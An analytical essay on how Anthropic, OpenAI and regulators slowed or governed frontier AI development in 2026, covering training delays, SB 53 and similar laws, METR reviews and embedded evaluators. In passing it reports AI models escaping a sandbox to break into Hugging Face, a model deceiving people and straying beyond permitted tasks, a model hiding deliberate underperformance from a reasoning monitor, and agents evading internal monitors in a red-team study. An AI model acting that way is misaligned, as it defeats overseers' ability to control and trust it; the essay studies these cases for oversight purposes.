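In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive had argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk could keep up. His follow-up essay on November 30 announced three restrictions at Anthropic itself. News reports sometimes ran them together, but they apply at different stages:

| Measure | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
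|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the company's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the company has improved its misuse classifiers |
| Waiting period | Using a new model that advances the frontier for research to make future models more capable | 14 days after the training of each such model |

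Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training because it wanted more time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will extend the delay if the work is not satisfactory by January.

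The six weeks therefore apply to training, and the pause in releases has no fixed end. The release pause covers new models, so customers can keep using those already on sale. The word "general" may also allow a limited release to selected partners, as with Mythos Preview in April.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Unless the company replaces them, these moves could slow capability research for longer than the six-week delay does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and more than 18,000 security problems that Anthropic had found and fixed in its own systems. He notes that Amodei called the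 steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

#### How much a 14-day wait slows research

During the waiting period, staff can use the new model for safety and security work and can continue capability research with older models. The delay to research depends on how much the new model would speed it up. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster than its predecessor does, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by about 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is seven days.

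Amodei recommends that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In the same two cases, a 90-day wait would cause delays of 15 and 45 days. BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's own rule to pressure from investors and competitors.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated how much delay the short version, with its 14-day waits, might add in a runaway process. If Anthropic could no longer stop its systems after six more generations, six waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considered even this figure generous because it assumes that nothing improves during the waits. He thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wanted Anthropic to stop.

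A 14-day wait before internal use would slow a very fast research cycle more than it slows today's research. If a model could build a better successor in a week, and older models could not, the wait would lengthen each cycle from 7 days to 21. It would also give the company two weeks to examine each model before using it to build the next. That is much better than a 24-hour review, but still a short time to understand a system that may be better at research than the people testing it.

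The rule also needs a definition of capability research. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a broad range, from writing code to filter data or making calculations on chips more efficient, to models building their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has to decide where ordinary engineering ends and restricted research begins, and which new models "advance the frontier". Without published definitions, outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept to the 14 days.

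### OpenAI's conditions on training, internal use and release

OpenAI had also begun to argue for slower development. On September 17, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". In a policy statement, OpenAI supported international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

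Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

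This is one of the clearest cases of a company withholding a finished model because of how it behaved. The decision did not follow from a capability threshold, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment as such. Under the framework, OpenAI considers misalignment mainly when judging whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are adequate. The case suggests that internal standards can stop a release even when the published ones don't clearly require it. But outsiders don't know what score GPT-6.1 needed, or whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same one. Cancelling a release also does not by itself prevent a company from using the model in its own research.

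On September 28, the day the shelving became public, OpenAI published its proposal to require structured safety documents for frontier reinforcement learning. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A developer would therefore have to explain what went wrong in earlier runs as well as how it had secured the next one.

Applying this condition to reinforcement learning is sensible because that is where a model learns to pursue goals and use tools, and because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so from OpenAI's research systems. Ideally the documents would be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI acknowledged that this is difficult because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. An aircraft maker can test a wing until it breaks and calculate a safety margin from the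 result, whereas a developer that continues training is changing the system it has just analysed, so its argument may be out of date before the run ends.

In November, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards at each stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the safeguards for research include training models in environments without an internet connection and stopping work automatically if a model is found to have reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Noticing a problem can take much longer, as it did with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took a week to learn about.

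OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But these requirements, like its alignment tests for internal use and its protections for release, are conditions on how the company handles a model and do not limit how quickly it may move to the next one. Among OpenAI's published rules, only the Critical level for self-improvement comes close to limiting that pace.

### Whether the threshold should stop anything

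Anthropic opposes an automatic halt, arguing that it would slow only the companies careful enough to adopt one. Amodei nevertheless writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company has not said what evidence would meet this condition.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. He supports the position called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and others, including Vitalik Buterin and Zvi Mowshowitz, replied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that a company's good practices can spread to its rivals, but does not think this justifies Anthropic's strategy. In his view, Anthropic's race toward superintelligence encourages rivals to race too, and the safety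 standard it sets for them is still far too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in autumn 2026, which doesn't fit the claim that a careful company always slows down alone. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic could afford a delay that Amodei called "very substantial", and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is little evidence of what a year's pause would cost, and a six-week delay would matter more to a company that was already behind. Still, if both leading companies can slow down voluntarily, a rule requiring a delay of similar length would not obviously ruin either.

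The critics are right that the research threshold did not cause these delays. OpenAI acted in response to cyber risks and its own models' behaviour. Anthropic announced its measures 20 days after its finding, but Amodei cited security and alignment as the reasons for the training delay, and the policy would have allowed training to begin on schedule. In November the threshold worked as a disclosure rule, but not a very good one, because readers learned the conclusion without the forecasts behind it.

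Disclosure still has some value here. Anthropic may have made its forecast-based finding earlier because the finding placed so little burden on the company. OpenAI did declare Astra Critical under a rule that called for a halt, but the halt was short, so we can infer little from the case about how a company would behave if it expected to lose a year.

A threshold could instead trigger a limited response, such as Anthropic extending its 14-day wait to 60 days once it finds that research has doubled in speed. The longer wait would set Anthropic back only a little if the finding was a false alarm, and by more the more research had actually accelerated, as in the calculation above. A rival might gain a few weeks, which would matter in a close race but is far less than it would gain from the indefinite pause that Anthropic considers unrealistic.

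Anthropic's framework on the pace of development is due in the same month that pretraining of its next model may begin. If the company published the framework before pretraining and specified the security and alignment results it requires before starting, outsiders could check whether it had waited for those results.

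## Laws, auditors and outside reviewers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. Before then, a company that broke its own framework risked little beyond bad publicity.

### What the laws require

SB 53 covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In their frameworks, these companies must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including help with weapons, serious autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control. They must also explain how they protect their models from theft.

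California's law requires developers to include capability thresholds, a requirement that a State Assembly committee added to the bill in 2025. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the law does not define which models are too dangerous to release. New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026) have passed similar laws. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

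| Rule | Status | Who sets the capability threshold | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company | Civil penalties if a company departs from its framework or misleads people about it |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The company | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | The company | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
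| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The company, which defines risk tiers and the risk it will accept | No fines of its own, but the EU can fine companies that break the AI Act |

These rules increase the consequences of breaking a promise, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to blocking 99 percent of dangerous requests breaks its framework if it blocks 98 percent, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a commitment to keep risk "acceptable." A company that expects to miss a condition can also change its framework first, but it then has to publish the change, so outsiders at least learn about it.

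SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and companies do not have to tell the public.

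In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, who thought such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might be necessary anyway. The concern about competition is weaker as long as the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

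### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyberattack, and the Midas Project saw no sign of the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at that level before large-scale internal use.

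OpenAI repeated its explanation from the model's system card that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It also said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, that OpenAI's own experts agreed, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

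OpenAI treated cyber ability and long-range autonomy inconsistently. It applied the High cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of positive evidence as a reason not to apply safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

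The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan reported no ruling. If the state took up the case, the penalty could reach millions of dollars. The dispute also shows how little SB 53 requires. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

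### OpenAI's separate legal framework

On May 28, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the EU code requires. The company said it wanted to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework would remain its basis for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

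Separating the two documents lets a company set itself strict or experimental rules more freely, because breaking them is not automatically illegal. But the separation reduces what the state can enforce. The new document has no counterpart to the sentence behind the Midas Project's complaint. It commits the company to "appropriate" mitigations but does not require misalignment safeguards at a particular cyber level. If SB 53 penalises only departures from the document a company designates, the same complaint would be much harder to bring today. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and did not.

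#### A lower bar for harm

The two documents define serious harm very differently:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| How it counts harm | No requirement that one incident cause it all | A single incident |

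The legal bar is at least twenty times lower for deaths and at least a hundred times lower for money. A cyberattack that killed 80 hospital patients would be catastrophic under the legal definition but fall far short of the other one. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total, but none would reach the legal bar.

The much lower bar for harm did not come with lower capability thresholds in biology. OpenAI uses three tiers, and the upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. A model that gives novices slightly less help than High requires is therefore in the lowest tier under both documents, even if that help would be enough for an attack that killed 80 people. OpenAI says it also considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level.

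The new framework covers more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework. It does not define levels for manipulation because the company is still exploring the subject. It also has tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to meeting part of this description in its September tests, where it usually hid deliberate underperformance from a monitor that read only its reasoning. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

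The document does usefully require OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year, and to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

A state can check whether a company follows its framework, but judging whether the company is right about the danger takes specialists. In October, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. They published their conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August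 Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the researchers did not change any conclusion at its request.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

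The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited will weaken as models improve. A company that relies on this argument needs better evidence about alignment before its next big jump in capability, because it may fail just as the danger increases.

Anthropic gives four arguments that it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. Each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". That conclusion follows only if the arguments don't share a weakness.

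Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a 10 percent chance of hidden misalignment. The company then runs an alignment test that would catch a misaligned model 80 percent of the time, and a well-behaved model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2 percent.

If the model can recognise tests, so that the company would catch it only 20 percent of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to

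(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2 percent.

Earlier models may have fooled their tests too, in which case the starting figure of 10 percent is also too low.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had more access when it returned to the subject in the autumn, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on secret evidence. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's judgement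 in place of Anthropic's.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

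Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so a company may choose its auditor before the standards are settled. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses the deadline would be breaking a promise to the White House but would not necessarily be violating any law.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but whether those tests show that the model is safe remains a scientific question. Cotra wants the evidence made public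 so that more people can work on it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release, which is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.

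Evaluators also had less freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. In September, Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

Anthropic started first, in October, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Its other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR can publish its conclusions without a veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

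OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, the company named four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for two of OpenAI's partners compare as follows:

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Models and safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
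| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, with nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI may request redactions |

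According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will study at least one internal-only model but can report on it only to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. This restriction is serious because outsiders know least about the conditions on internal use. The staff take no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for further access it refused, so readers can judge what the report might have missed.

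In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research similarly stresses its right to explain the limits of its work in public. But it cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees with complaints, who may be the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

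METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work. He welcomes the programme and considers all four good choices, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

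Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told MPR News that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

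#### No power to block a release

None of these published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI decides what to do with the model. At Anthropic, METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion, which could embarrass the company into delaying a release.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its regulator away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also advised Anthropic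 on its first policy in 2023.

These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since its October review plainly criticised Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic still had a veto. A company that dropped an evaluator after a critical report would also draw attention to the report. The arrangement is most likely to fail unnoticed, if evaluators soften their criticism to keep their access.

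### Ratings of the frameworks

Outside reviewers also compare the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has the most detailed scoring. It graded twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice in each area from the other frameworks would have scored only 52 percent, so on many criteria no company did well. The lack of numerical limits on risk was among the most common gaps.

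A low score means that a framework falls short of what its reviewers would expect in an industry such as aviation or nuclear power. The scores don't measure how much a company reduces risk, and they predate the new versions of the frameworks that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI issued in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's index assesses nine companies twice a year and also compares their promises over time. According to KQED, the latest edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. A single grade for a document can hide such a change if the company adds detail elsewhere.

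Ratings of documents also miss much of what companies do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no published threshold clearly required it. xAI published exact limits, then explained away a result that did not fit them. A reviewer who rewards precision would credit xAI's limits but not OpenAI's decision.

Outside reviewers need access to a company to find out what happens inside it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs. Its Preparedness Framework did not change in the meantime, so a rating of that document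 would not have reflected the improvement.
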